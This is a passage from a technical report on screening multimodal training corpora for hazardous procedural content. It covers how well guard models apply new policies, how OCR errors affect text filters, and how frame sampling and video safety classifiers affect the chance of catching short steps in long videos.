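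The two recall figures are very different, but both results show that LlavaGuard's verdicts under its own policy contained almost no information about what Google considered dangerous. About 67% of Google's images were violations, so flagging images at random would give a precision of about 67%. LlavaGuard's precision was no better than this in either the technical report, where it flagged practically everything, or the model card, where it flagged a little under half of both the violations and the harmless images.

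With Google's policy text, the same model flagged 90% of the violations and about 39% of the harmless images. That false-alarm rate is still high, but the verdicts now helped distinguish violations from harmless images. LlavaGuard could apply, at least roughly, a policy it had not seen in training. Most of its apparent failure came from scoring its verdicts under one policy against labels based on another.

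Policy wording may also explain the results on pictures of weapons. LlavaGuard's standard policy allows weapons in a legal and safe context, so a model that correctly applies it would rate an ordinary photograph of a gun as safe, which counts as an error in a test that treats every gun as unsafe. Xu and colleagues adapted their instructions to each test's definitions, but the model's training may have outweighed those instructions. The two tests also used different images and perhaps different versions of LlavaGuard.

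SafeVision scored 98.9% accuracy on the weapon pictures from Xu and colleagues, but that figure may not reflect how often it flags safe images. Several nudity filters scored zero on the same pictures. A nudity filter passes pictures of guns, so it would have scored above zero if the set had included any safe images. The set therefore seems to contain only unsafe ones. If so, a program that flagged every image would score 100%.

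Even on the same dataset, results can vary widely between research groups. *SingGuard* reports an F1 of 0.49 for Llama Guard 4 on UnsafeBench, the collection by Qu and colleagues, while *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.07. The most likely reason is that the two teams gave the model different instructions. Google warns in its model card that ShieldGemma 2 is "highly sensitive" to how users describe their safety principles, and this seems true of guard models in general.

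### What happens when the policy changes

Song and colleagues built a test of whether guard models apply the policy they are given. It pairs each of 265 images with seven or eight different policies on average. For example, a policy for ordinary social media allows a picture of a real weapon, while a policy for schools forbids even toy guns and lightsabers.

To label the images consistently, the team had three VLMs answer factual questions about each one, such as whether it shows a real weapon or comes from a news report, and took the majority answer. A simple program then applied each policy's rules to those answers. People who took the test without seeing the labels agreed with those labels 89% of the time.

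The main test uses pairs of cases with the same image but different policies, so that the correct verdict changes. A model gets credit for a pair only if both of its verdicts are right. Deciding by coin toss would succeed on about 25% of the pairs, and giving the same answer every time would succeed on none.

| Model | Pairs correct | Accuracy on unfamiliar policies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.6% | 50.7% |
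| SafeGuard-VL | 4.0% | 51.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 4.5% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6% | 78.3% |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion | 72.1% | 69.9% |

The established guard models did worse than a coin flip because they mostly decided whether a picture looked risky and then kept to that answer. SafeGuard-VL's developers trained it to handle changing policies, and *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that it clearly beat earlier methods on their own test, but that skill hardly carried over to this one.

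PolicyShiftGuard did much better because Song and colleagues trained it on matched pairs, with a penalty whenever the model failed to give a higher "unsafe" score under the stricter policy than under the more lenient one. Training on the same pairs without this penalty made the model worse. But PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy fell from 86% on the kinds of policy it had trained on to 70% on unfamiliar ones, and a policy on weapons-relevant procedures would be unfamiliar.

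Other 2026 models show more modest progress. SingGuard's training data includes images whose labels change when a rule is added, narrowed or removed. It was 74% accurate under changing rules, compared with 65% for a general VLM of the same size. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91% on categories designed separately from its training categories, but that test used generated text, not images. Its developers had about ten times as much text data as image data, and they describe image safety data as much harder to obtain.

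These tests also mostly cover things visible in a picture. The violence rules in Song and colleagues' test depend on facts such as the type of weapon and the presence of blood, but not on whether the picture explains how to make something. The team found that models handled nudity and violence better than categories that require finer details, such as text inside images. Pictures that explain procedures probably belong with the harder categories.

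### Do general models make guard models unnecessary?

A general VLM can also take an image and a policy, and the best ones follow instructions far better than the small models on which most guard models are built. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no training for the task, was right more often than PolicyShiftGuard on unfamiliar policies, and newer general models have come out since. Specialised training can even make a model perform worse. Xu and colleagues tested models on eight categories missing from SafeVision's training data, including guns, fire and gambling. SafeVision did only about as well as the general models, while LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3 Vision did much worse.

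Other results favour a small safety model over large general ones. On the weapon pictures in *SingGuard*, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both had an F1 of 0.87, while the 4-billion-parameter version of SingGuard reached 0.98. The gap was larger on UnsafeBench, where GPT-5.1 scored 0.54, Gemini 3 Pro 0.50 and SingGuard 0.80. SingGuard had an advantage there because its training data includes UnsafeBench's training images. It could learn from examples what the annotators counted as unsafe, while the general models had only a description. A developer with a few thousand labelled images could give a small model the same advantage for a weapons policy.

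General models also tend to flag too much. On Google's "dangerous content" images, GPT-4o mini caught 99% of the violations but, judging from the published figures, also flagged about 37% of the harmless images. Chi and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes refused to classify an image, and they counted each refusal as "unsafe". Doing the same in a filter would be natural but would remove more harmless material. These are older models. On Lv and colleagues' image sets, the newer GPT-5.4 raised few false alarms, though Claude Opus 4.6 raised many more.

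Larger models are better at applying a new policy. In Song and colleagues' test, the general model Qwen2.5-VL got 5% of the pairs right with 7 billion parameters and 27% with 72 billion. Reasoning before answering also helped the general model Qwen3.5. But PolicyShiftGuard did better when it learned to answer immediately, so a small model with the right training may not need to reason at length.

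A developer with a new weapons policy and no labelled images would therefore do better to start with the strongest general model available than with an existing guard model. The main reason to train a specialised model is that a small one is much cheaper to run on billions of images. Training one would also help if the general model keeps misjudging borderline cases that a model could learn to judge from examples.

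### Adapting a guard model to a corpus

The new policy could combine Llama Guard 3 Vision's list of weapons, ShieldGemma 2's test of whether content facilitates harm, and the distinction between general education and detailed instructions in LlavaGuard's rules on substances. It should leave out intent, because a technical drawing usually reveals nothing about it. Since small changes of wording can alter the verdicts, a developer should also try several versions that mean the same thing and count the images whose verdicts change.

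Xu and colleagues explained a new category to SafeVision by giving it a definition and a few written descriptions of example images, each with the correct verdict. This method doesn't require collecting hazardous images. The 8-billion-parameter version did best with four examples, but the 2-billion version tended to keep using its old categories.

Training images don't come with a user's question or a chatbot's reply, so a developer would have to give the model the caption or the surrounding page instead. Some guard models are poorly suited to this input. Chi and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 Vision on only one image per prompt, and ShieldGemma 2 can't process a sequence of text and pictures. For a page with six photographs of a procedure, a general VLM or a new guard model would be a better choice.

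Separating facts from rules, as Song and colleagues do, could also help here. For the bread policy, a model might record whether an image shows dough, whether it has numbered steps and whether it gives quantities. A simple program would then decide what to remove. If the policy changed, the developer could apply the new rules to the stored answers instead of rerunning the model on the whole corpus, as long as the original questions covered what the new rules need.

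The developer would then have to test the filter on procedural images, including harmless ones that resemble the target. For bread, the test should contain the bread-plaiting diagram, a photograph of a finished loaf, and a diagram of how to plait hair. A model that only recognises bread will flag the loaf, and one that only recognises diagrams will flag the hair diagram. If the policy is changed to prohibit hairdressing instead, the model should flag the hair diagram and pass the bread diagram.

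Passing this test would show that a model can apply a rule about procedures when the subject is familiar. Most VLMs can recognize dough, but they may not be able to identify which of two similar laboratory steps is hazardous. Testing that would require people with the relevant technical training to label at least a small set of real images.

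## How much can be caught by reading the text inside images?

Developers already have good text filters, so they can screen an image by extracting its words and passing them to one. This could catch many of the slides, scanned pages and labelled diagrams that CLIP and guard models handle badly. It can't catch anything shown without words, and some items are lost at every step before the text filter. No one seems to have published a test of the whole process on hazardous procedures, so any estimate has to combine tests of its parts.

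### A slide and a scanned page

Suppose again that bread-making is the unwanted procedure, and that the corpus contains two items on it. One is a slide from a baking course, saved as an image, with a title, four numbered steps and a drawing that has labels such as "25 min". The other is a scanned PDF page from a 1920s cookbook, with two columns of print, a small table of oven temperatures and a pencilled note in the margin.

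The software first has to check whether an item contains text that only OCR can extract. Many PDFs store their text digitally, so a program can copy it out, as Hugging Face did with most of its PDFs. The classifier that picked out the rest for OCR looked at eight random pages and some properties of the whole file, so it could miss a short scanned appendix in a long digital report. For the slide, a small detector would look for areas of text.

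The next step is transcription. A classical OCR engine such as Tesseract finds lines of print and recognises the characters in each one, and other software then works out the reading order. A VLM-based system does both at once by generating the page's text from beginning to end. If the software reads straight across both columns of the cookbook page, it mixes the bread recipe with the text beside it, and a classifier may not recognise either.

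The numbered steps on the slide are easy to read, but the text in the drawing is harder. Hugging Face found that text from inside charts often came out as stray letters and numbers, so it removed passages from figures if fewer than 80% of the characters were letters. This rule makes a corpus more readable, but it would delete "25 min". If a model will train on the picture as well as the text, the hazard filter should run on the transcript before this cleaning.

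Finally, a text classifier scores the transcript, ideally together with the caption and the surrounding page.

### How accurate is OCR now?

*olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) describes a rapid shift in OCR from pipelines of several small programs to single VLMs, which were rare in the field before 2025. The paper's benchmark consists of yes/no tests, such as whether an exact phrase appears in the output or a table cell has the right neighbour. The table shows the percentage of tests passed. The first three rows come from *olmOCR 2* and the last two from *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026).

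| System | Old scans | Tables | Formulas in papers | Small print | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker 1.10.1 (pipeline, 2025) | 33.5 | 72.9 | 83.8 | 85.7 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-OCR (VLM, 2025) | 33.3 | 80.2 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 75.7 |
| olmOCR 2 (VLM, 2025) | 47.7 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 81.9 | 82.4 |
| Infinity-Parser2-Pro (VLM, 2026) | 58.2 | 91.2 | 88.1 | 92.5 | 87.6 |
| OCRia-1 (VLM, 2026) | 48.9 | 92.9 | 89.6 | 93.7 | 84.6 |

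Small differences in this table mean little. When Rangapur and colleagues reran six competing systems, the overall scores were 1.8 to 5.7 points lower than the published ones.

Old scans are clearly the weak point. One wrong letter is enough to fail a test for an exact phrase, so the score can be 50% even when more than half of each page is legible. A classifier that reads the whole page might not be affected by one wrong letter.

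The systems do worse on handwriting. The nine that Rangapur and colleagues compared passed between 2% and 41% of the handwriting tests on a set of difficult French pages, so they would probably miss the pencilled note in the cookbook. Results vary most on charts. OCRia-1 passed 85% of the tests on chart data in business documents, while two of the other systems passed almost none.

The language of a document can matter even more. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on computer-generated images of sentences in 158 scripts. If we count a sentence as read when at least 95% of its characters are right, the best model read 95% of the sentences in Latin script and 83% of those in nine other major scripts, including Arabic and Cyrillic. No model read more than 8% of the sentences in the remaining 148 scripts, some of which, such as Khmer and Sinhala, have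 millions of users.

Classical OCR engines still have some uses. Gagnier, Gagnier and Kirubakaran (2026) found in *KazakhOCR* that a classical engine made fewer character errors than three general VLMs on Kazakh, which is written in three scripts. But *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (2025) found that Tesseract's errors on photographs of clinical reports rose with blur and uneven lighting.

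### Invented text and shrunken pages

A VLM that can't read a page may write something plausible instead. Kargaran and colleagues found that models often turned an unfamiliar script into fluent text in a familiar one. Hugging Face's OCR model made up whole paragraphs on blank pages and on pages that were mostly pictures. This affected only about 0.1% of pages, and Hugging Face could find them because the invented text always began with "The". But a drawing on a page that is mostly pictures might teach a procedure, and the text filter would receive only harmless prose.

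A model can also invent text when a page contains too much of it. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) presents a model that compresses a page into a small number of image tokens. In an example from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), the model's transcript was almost perfect for a page with 2,500 tokens of text but entirely invented for one with 3,500. A classical OCR engine is more likely to produce garbage, which is easy to detect.

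Image size also matters, because corpus builders often store shrunken images. Rangapur and colleagues tested OCRia-1 on the same pages at different sizes. At the benchmark's normal size, 1,288 pixels on the longer side, it passed 92% of the small-print tests. When they shrank the pages to what works out at roughly 460 by 590 pixels, it passed 8%. A developer should therefore run OCR on the original file before resizing it.

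### What a page costs

Copying the stored text out of a PDF takes very little computing time. The fastest programs that Hugging Face timed took about 0.0045 seconds per page, or a little over an hour for a million pages. OCR needs a GPU. Hugging Face's system read 5.17 pages per second, or 54 GPU-hours per million pages. OCRia-1, on a newer GPU, reads 10.21 pages per second, or 27 GPU-hours per million.

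At an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour, these figures work out to about $215 and $110 per million pages, or 0.02 and 0.01 cents per page. Large general models can cost far more. Poznanski and colleagues paid about 12 cents per page to have Claude Sonnet 4 rebuild pages as HTML, although that took several passes per page and is harder than transcription.

### How OCR errors reach the text filter

The simplest text filter is a list of keywords, which misses misspelt words. *Advances in Automatic Chemical Spelling Correction* (Sayle and Lowe, 2012) lists six misspellings of pyrimidine, a common and harmless chemical name, including "pyrmidine" and "pyrimidinc", from US patents granted between January and May of that year. *Improved chemical text mining of patents* (Sayle, Petrov, Winter and colleagues, 2011), an earlier analysis of 12 million patents, found that OCR errors and typos were the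 main obstacle to extracting chemical structures, and that automatic spelling correction helped greatly.

A simple calculation shows when this matters. If OCR gets each character wrong with probability *c*, and the errors are independent, a term of *n* letters survives intact with probability

(1 − c)ⁿ

If the text-recognition software misreads 2% of characters, a keyword list has a 78% chance of catching a single appearance of a 12-letter term. If it misreads 10%, the chance falls to 28%. When the term appears five times on a page, the list will almost certainly catch it at least once at the 2% error rate, and has an 81% chance of doing so at 10%. Keyword lists are therefore least reliable on bad scans and for terms that appear only once.

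A classifier that reads whole passages can still use the other words when some are misread. The best evidence on how many errors it can tolerate comes from ancient Greek papyri. Repushko and Chepel (2026), in *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, trained small classifiers on clean text, then tested them on copies with a controlled share of wrong characters. The table shows the average share of wrong characters the models could tolerate while keeping 90% of their original score.

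| Task | Characters wrong |
|---|---|
| Tell documents from literature | 20% |
| Identify the type of document | 7.5% |
| Identify the subtype, or search for a word or phrase | 5% |
| Estimate the date | 3% |

Real recognition errors harmed classification less than artificial ones. Repushko and Chepel also ran a handwriting recogniser on 373 papyri, and it got a median of 22% of the characters wrong. The document-type classifier still had an average F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.50 on text with the same number of artificial errors. They think this is because real errors come in runs and leave more of the text intact.

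This suggests that a hazard filter reading noisy OCR text will usually still identify a page's general subject but may fail to distinguish a hazardous procedure from a similar harmless one. But papyri are very different from technical manuals, and larger classifiers may tolerate more noise.

Most printed pages are much cleaner than that. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of old Polish text, mostly from OCR. It counted words that looked wrong, such as those with a digit or symbol in the middle. These made up 1.6% of the words in the typical scanned document and 21% in the worst. The real error rate must be higher, because some wrong words look normal.

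Noise can also cause false alarms. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (*Toxicity of the Commons*, 2024) tried a toxicity classifier built for web text on digitised historical documents. It tended to give higher scores to text with many capital letters and overreacted to words such as "fear" and "army". They trained a new classifier, Celadon, on about 640,000 samples from old books and newspapers, many with OCR errors. Developers can also add artificial OCR errors to clean training text, which made classifiers much more robust in *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation* (2021). A text filter for CBRN content would probably need similar training to be reliable on scans.

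### The losses multiply

An item gets caught only if every step works, so the recall of the whole route is the product of the recalls of its steps. Suppose that a corpus contains 1,000 images that teach bread-making, and that 700 of them include enough text to reveal this. With invented but plausible rates, the result is:

| Step | Share that succeeds | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| The image has enough text | 70% | 700 |
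| The detector notices the text | 95% | 665 |
| OCR produces a usable transcript | 80% | 532 |
| The classifier flags the transcript | 90% | 479 |

Running OCR on the images and classifying the extracted text catches 68% of the images with enough text and 48% of all images, even though the classifier's recall is 90%. Raising that recall to 99% would catch 48 more images, while perfect OCR would catch 120 more. The developer has to measure the classifier's recall on real OCR output, because its recall on clean text is likely to be higher.

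Some losses are easy to see. In Hugging Face's project, extraction failed for about 14% of the files sent to OCR, compared with 1% of the others. The failed files dropped out of the corpus because it was text-only. A corpus that also keeps page images could include such files unscreened, unless the developer removes them or checks them another way.

### What builders of document corpora filtered

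After OCR, Hugging Face sorted the documents by language, removed exact copies, filtered spam out of the English part, removed near-copies, and then removed email and IP addresses. It describes no filter for hazardous content. It released classifiers with the corpus, including ones for educational value and OCR quality. Another scores text for its usefulness as instruction, and under its scoring guide, how-to guides and instruction manuals get at least four points out of five. Hugging Face used that classifier only to remove spam, but a developer who used it to select the highest-scoring documents would get a larger share of procedures.

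These classifiers also process only the first 2,048 tokens of a document, plus the last 2,048 if it has more than 10,000 characters. One document in twenty has more than about 68,000 characters, and at four characters per token, the classifiers process at most a quarter of it. This is probably enough to recognise spam, but a hazard filter built the same way would miss a procedure in the middle of a long manual.

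Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) filtered for harmful content when building *Common Corpus*, a dataset of about two trillion tokens that includes many digitised books and newspapers. They developed Celadon to screen this older material after OCR, but its five categories are four kinds of discrimination plus violence, so it wouldn't recognise a dry technical procedure. They also used a language model to correct OCR errors, and on badly damaged text it sometimes rewrites the passage instead. A hazard filter that runs only after such a step may be screening text that was never on the page.

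*The German Commons* (2025) also used Celadon, and reports that about 95% of paragraphs scored 0. It adds that no paragraph scored above 3 on a scale from 0 to 7, but this is less informative because, according to Arnett and colleagues, Celadon's scores in each category only go up to 3.

### Pictures without words

Reading the text can't help with a drawing that uses only arrows to show how to plait a loaf, a photograph of a baker's hands, or a picture of unlabelled equipment. Labels such as "A" and "B" help little if the key is on another page. Reading on-screen text from sampled video frames would also miss a movement that a demonstrator shows without describing it.

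Newer OCR models describe pictures as well as reading text. OCRia-1 writes a sentence about each photograph and converts flowcharts into a text notation that can record which way the arrows point. That could help with the arrows that CLIP fails to read, but the benchmarks Rangapur and colleagues used don't score these descriptions, so their accuracy is unknown.

An image with an empty or very short transcript still needs a visual check, because the text filter had little or no text to classify and its result doesn't show that the image is safe.

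## How can long videos be screened without examining every frame?

A movement that nobody describes in words appears only in a video's frames. An hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 of them, and LAION-BVD's 13.5 million hours would have about 1.5 trillion at that rate, so developers have to work from a small sample. A few hundred well-spaced frames can cover nearly every step in an hour of video, but models often fail to recognise a brief event even when the sample includes it. Another limitation is that the published video safety classifiers target violence, sex and similar content rather than technical procedures.

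### Frames, shots and keyframes

In video shot at 30 frames per second, most frames add almost nothing to the one before. Compressed video files therefore store a complete picture, called a keyframe, only every few seconds, and store mainly the changes for the frames in between. Software can decode keyframes without the other frames, so sampling them takes little computation, but their positions depend on compression and have little to do with what matters in the video. Researchers also use "keyframe" for any frame that a program selects as informative, and that is the meaning used from here on.

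Frames from the same shot (the stretch of video between two cuts) tend to look alike, so a few dozen frames may be enough to show what a ten-minute video is about. If the video teaches a procedure, those frames may miss the decisive step, which can last a few seconds in the middle of a long shot.

### The chance of seeing a short step

The simplest method is uniform sampling, which takes one frame every *D* seconds. Suppose that a step lasts *L* seconds and starts at a random moment. The wait from its start to the next sampled frame is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to *D* seconds, and the sample includes the step if the wait is shorter than *L*. The chance of this is

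*L*/*D* if *L* is shorter than *D*, and 1 otherwise.

Sampling one frame per minute gives a one in six chance of capturing a 10-second step, while sampling one every 5 seconds always captures it.

Many systems fix the number of frames instead of the interval, so the chance depends on the length of the video:

| Sample | Interval | Chance of seeing a 10-second step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 frames from 3.5 minutes | 10.5 s | 95% |
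| 20 frames from 30 minutes | 90 s | 11% |
| 64 frames from an hour | 56 s | 18% |
| 768 frames from an hour | 4.7 s | 100% |

Sampling 20 frames per video would be nearly enough for the half of LAION-BVD videos that run under three and a half minutes, but would miss most short steps in videos of half an hour or more.

### Seeing a frame is not recognising it

A sampled frame is useful only if the model can tell what it shows. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models with questions about 1,000 videos. Each answer depends on a brief event, such as an object falling. The best model, Seed-2.0-Pro, got 39.6% right, while people got 84% on a sample of the questions.

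Sampling more frames improved accuracy for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 26.9% at one frame per second to 38.3% at five, but was no higher at sixteen. To test whether the sampled frames had missed the event, two annotators checked the frames that open-weight models received for 300 of the questions at eight frames per second. They judged the frames sufficient for 278 to 291 of the questions, depending on the model, but the models answered only 21–32% of those correctly.

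These results probably understate how well a procedure filter would work. Most of the events lasted a second or less, and a multiple-choice answer counted only if the model chose it in every tested ordering of the options. A 10-second step is easier to notice, and a filter only has to recognise it, not count or describe it.

Finding the right frames still matters a great deal. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) tested Gemini on counting a ball's bounces. Gemini was right 19.6% of the time with the original video, 29.3% with four frames per second, and 68.6% with frames from just around each bounce. Some of that last gain may come from Gemini counting the groups of frames instead of the bounces.

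### Choosing frames by what they show

One alternative to uniform sampling is to find the cuts and take a frame from each shot. *TransNet V2* (Souček and Lokoč, 2020) presents a widely used neural network for finding cuts and gradual transitions, but reports that it still misses some and detects others that aren't there. The method suits edited videos in which each step has its own shot. But if somebody films a whole demonstration in one take, a single frame has to represent all of it.

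A second option is to cluster the frames. Software computes an embedding for each frame, groups similar embeddings and keeps one frame per group. This can find several distinct scenes within a single shot, but a step that looks much like the minute before it may end up in the same group and be left out.

*Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in a method called InfoShot. InfoShot splits a video at the points where the embeddings before and after differ most, then takes one typical and one unusual frame from each part. The team compared it with other methods on artificial videos that contain an unrelated image for less than a second, and on real videos of crime and violence. The table shows how often the sampled frames included the event.

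| Method | Artificial events, one frame per 2 s | Real events, one frame per 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 12.9% | 60.6% |
| Clustering | 46.7% | 58.3% |
| TransNet V2 | 50.9% | 37.6% |
| InfoShot | 84.7% | 63.8% |

The unusual frame accounts for InfoShot's success on the artificial events. When Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a second typical frame, the hit rate fell to 1%.

InfoShot's advantage nearly disappears on the real events, which probably last long enough for evenly spaced frames to catch most of them. TransNet V2 did much worse than uniform sampling on these events. This version took the frames most likely to be cuts, so it may have missed long stretches of uncut footage. A step in a technical procedure seems more like the real events than the artificial ones, since it lasts for seconds and may not look unusual. TikTok uses InfoShot to moderate videos, and Zhao and colleagues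 report higher recall there but give no figures.

### Using a text description to choose frames

If the developer knows what to look for, a program can use CLIP or a similar model to score frames against a description and keep the best matches. The highest-scoring frames often come from the same few seconds, so *Adaptive Keyframe Sampling for Long Video Understanding* (2025) presents a method, AKS, that balances relevance against coverage of the whole video. *QCA* (2026) first divides the frame budget among segments of the video, then picks relevant frames that differ from each other.

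These methods usually score only frames at regular intervals, so they can't select anything that happens in between. *FORTE* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by choosing which frames to score as it goes. It scores some evenly spaced frames and uses their scores to estimate the relevance of nearby frames. It then scores more frames where the estimates are high or the gaps are long, and selects a set that balances relevance and coverage.

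Huang and colleagues tested the selected frames by having Qwen3-VL-8B use them to answer four sets of questions about long videos (LongVideoBench, Video-MME, LVBench and MLVU). The table shows average accuracy when the program could score one frame for every two seconds of video.

| Frames given to the model | Uniform | Highest-scoring frames | FORTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.4% | 55.9% | 58.3% |
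| 16 | 54.4% | 58.4% | 60.5% |
| 32 | 58.2% | 60.8% | 63.6% |
| 64 | 60.3% | 64.6% | 66.1% |

Using 16 frames selected with FORTE worked as well as using 64 evenly spaced ones. The gain at 64 frames was largest on LVBench, whose videos are around an hour long (from 41.0% to 50.7%), and smallest on Video-MME (from 67.7% to 69.9%). Doubling the number of scored frames added only 0.3 points to the average. Selection also seems to help when more frames are used, since *MarKey* (2026) reports a gain of about four points over uniform sampling at 128 frames.

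A filter would probably gain less, because each benchmark question specifies what to look for. When Zhao and colleagues gave AKS a generic prompt instead, its sample included only 27.8% of the real events, less than half as many as uniform sampling. A developer would have to write descriptions of the hazardous steps, and CLIP is poor at matching technical images with fine-grained descriptions. Even with specific questions, AKS included slightly fewer of the brief events than uniform sampling in Liu and colleagues' test (567 of 609, compared with 582), and it didn't consistently improve the answers.

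### Looking twice

A coarse-to-fine search starts with a sparse sample of the whole video, then takes more frames from the parts that look relevant. *Does Your Vision-Language Model Get Lost in the Long Video Sampling Dilemma?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL reached 52.2% accuracy with 225 frames chosen this way, about the same as with 768 evenly spaced frames.

The first pass only has to identify what the video is about, so that the second can examine it closely. Sampling one frame per minute misses five out of six 10-second steps, but it is enough to identify the topic. In a half-hour baking video, nearly every frame shows a kitchen, flour or dough, even if the baker plaits the loaf for only ten seconds. A transcript could also help locate the step, because a phrase like "now fold it over" has a timestamp.

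This works less well when the hazardous step is a short part of a video about something else. It also sends every harmless baking video to the second pass, so it saves little if the subject is common.

Video platforms apply the same principle to whole videos. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a moderation system for platforms that receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day. A small model checks all of them and passes only the suspicious ones to a large vision-language model.

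### Giving the model the whole video

Some vision-language models accept video directly or take hundreds of frames at once. A sample of 768 frames, the maximum for Qwen2.5-VL, is certain to include a 10-second step in an hour-long video. The model can also compare frames and follow their order, which matters because the same actions may form a procedure only in the right sequence. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the frames, accuracy fell from 27.3% to 19.4% for Qwen3.6-27B and by smaller amounts for two other models.

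However, a model may miss one short event among hundreds of frames. In Liu and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 41% of the time on videos of 5 to 10 seconds and 5% of the time on videos longer than three minutes, though few of the videos were that long. *TempCore* (2025) compares uniform sampling with the best window of consecutive frames, which the experimenters could identify only because they knew the right answers. The best window did 25 percentage points better on long videos and 10 points better on short ones. These figures probably exaggerate the possible gain, since trying many windows gives a model more chances to be right by luck.

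A developer could split a long video into overlapping clips of about a minute and run the model on each. That would make the search easier, but it would cost more, and the developer would have to combine many results.

### Video safety classifiers

*SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) presents an 8-billion-parameter guard model for video that covers six categories: sexual content, abuse, violence, misinformation, illegal activities and extremism. The training and test data come from a collection of two million real and AI-generated clips. Several AI models labelled each clip after exchanging assessments, and people checked samples.

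SafeWatch takes one frame per event, and an event can include several consecutive shots. To train a network to find events, the team ran a shot detector called AutoShot on 742 videos and had people correct the results, mainly by merging shots that belonged together. On 74 test videos, the network's F1 was 94.6, compared with 87.8 for AutoShot and 82.4 for TransNet V2.

On real videos, SafeWatch averaged 72.6% accuracy across the categories, compared with 43.4% for GPT-4o. It also scored 87.8% on firearms, a category missing from its training data, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did almost as well. A gun is usually visible in a single frame, so the firearms score is only weak evidence that SafeWatch could learn to recognise a procedure.

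Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) introduced a smaller, faster successor, *SafeLens*. They found wrong labels in the SafeWatch data, including a video with unverified medical claims that was labelled safe. They used a statistical method to remove clips that seemed to make the model worse, and trained on the remaining 48,000.

SafeLens samples between 2 and 20 frames per video, at most one per second. A small classifier makes a first judgement from the internal activations of a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model. If the classifier's confidence is below 90%, the vision-language model reasons about the frames, using a caption for each one, before classifying the video.

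| Model | 535 AI-generated clips | 1,004 real videos |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLens | 76.7% | 83.7% |
| SafeWatch | 59.5% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 54.5% |

The table shows average accuracy across the six categories and a "safe" class. SafeWatch scores lower here than in its own paper, partly because Nahin and colleagues counted safe videos separately, so correctly labeling a video "safe" no longer raised the scores for the other categories. SafeLens had an advantage because its training data and both test sets come from the SafeWatch collection.

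SafeLens wrongly flagged about 20% of the safe AI-generated clips and 10% of the safe real videos. Those rates would be far too high for a training corpus. The AI-generated clips last only six seconds on average, so the test on them doesn't measure whether SafeLens can find a short step in a long video.

Neither classifier covers technical procedures. The policy text that Nahin and colleagues gave the models forbids selling weapons and showing explosions, robberies or military action, but has no rule about instructions, so a calm demonstration at a laboratory bench would not violate it. Two other recent guard models, *OmniGuard* (2025) and *GuardReasoner-Omni*, also classify audio, which could help when a demonstrator explains a step aloud. Both are general safety models, and OmniGuard's larger version averaged only 47.5% on the AI-generated clips.

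A developer training a classifier to detect procedures would also need different data. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026) lists the limits of existing harmful-video datasets. Some label a whole video without marking when the harm begins, one provides only a few frames per video, and in another the harmful content is present from the first frame. None of these would be much use for testing whether a model can find ten hazardous seconds in a half-hour video.

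### From frame scores to one verdict

A filter that scores frames separately has to combine the scores. Suppose a filter for bread-making samples 30 frames from a video, and the one frame of a loaf being plaited scores 0.9 while the others score 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would flag the video if it used the maximum score, 0.9, but not if it used the mean, 0.13. Taking the mean makes sense for judging what a video is mostly about, but it can miss short steps.

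Taking the maximum is therefore the natural choice for a hazard filter. Chen and colleagues did the equivalent when they tested image guard models on video, flagging a video if the model flagged any of its frames. The drawback is that every extra frame is another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags a harmless frame with probability *f*, the chance that it passes all *n* frames of a harmless video is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

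1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Frames examined | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 1,800 (half an hour at one per second) | 83% | over 99.9% |

To keep false alarms at 1% of half-hour videos when sampling one frame per second, the filter could wrongly flag only about one frame in 180,000. Sampling more often helps catch short steps, but the developer must then either accept more false alarms or raise the threshold for flagging a frame, which makes the filter miss more relevant frames.

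The formula assumes independent errors, but a filter that misclassifies a lump of clay as dough will probably do so for as long as the clay is in view. In the extreme case, all the frames in a shot are right or wrong together, and *n* is effectively the number of shots. A half-hour video with 30 shots would then have a 26% chance of a false alarm at *f* = 1%, instead of near certainty. A developer should measure the false-alarm rate on real harmless videos of different lengths.

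Requiring several hits reduces false alarms. With 200 frames and *f* = 0.1%, the chance of three or more false hits is about 0.1%, compared with 18% for at least one. This also assumes independence, so the hits should come from different shots. However, the filter will miss a video in which only one sampled frame shows the hazard.

A stricter rule would require hits on different steps in the right order, such as mixing, kneading and then shaping. Three false hits on three different steps would be in the right order only one time in six. The rule suits a full demonstration, but it fails if the video opens with the finished loaf or shows only the one step that matters.

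A model that processes all the frames together can avoid a fixed rule, but it still has to trade misses against false alarms. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such models on warning of accidents in 740 videos, 259 of them harmless. Models that caught more of the dangers also tended to raise more false alarms, and those with high recall issued warnings on most of the harmless clips.

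## Where can training labels come from when hazardous images are rare?

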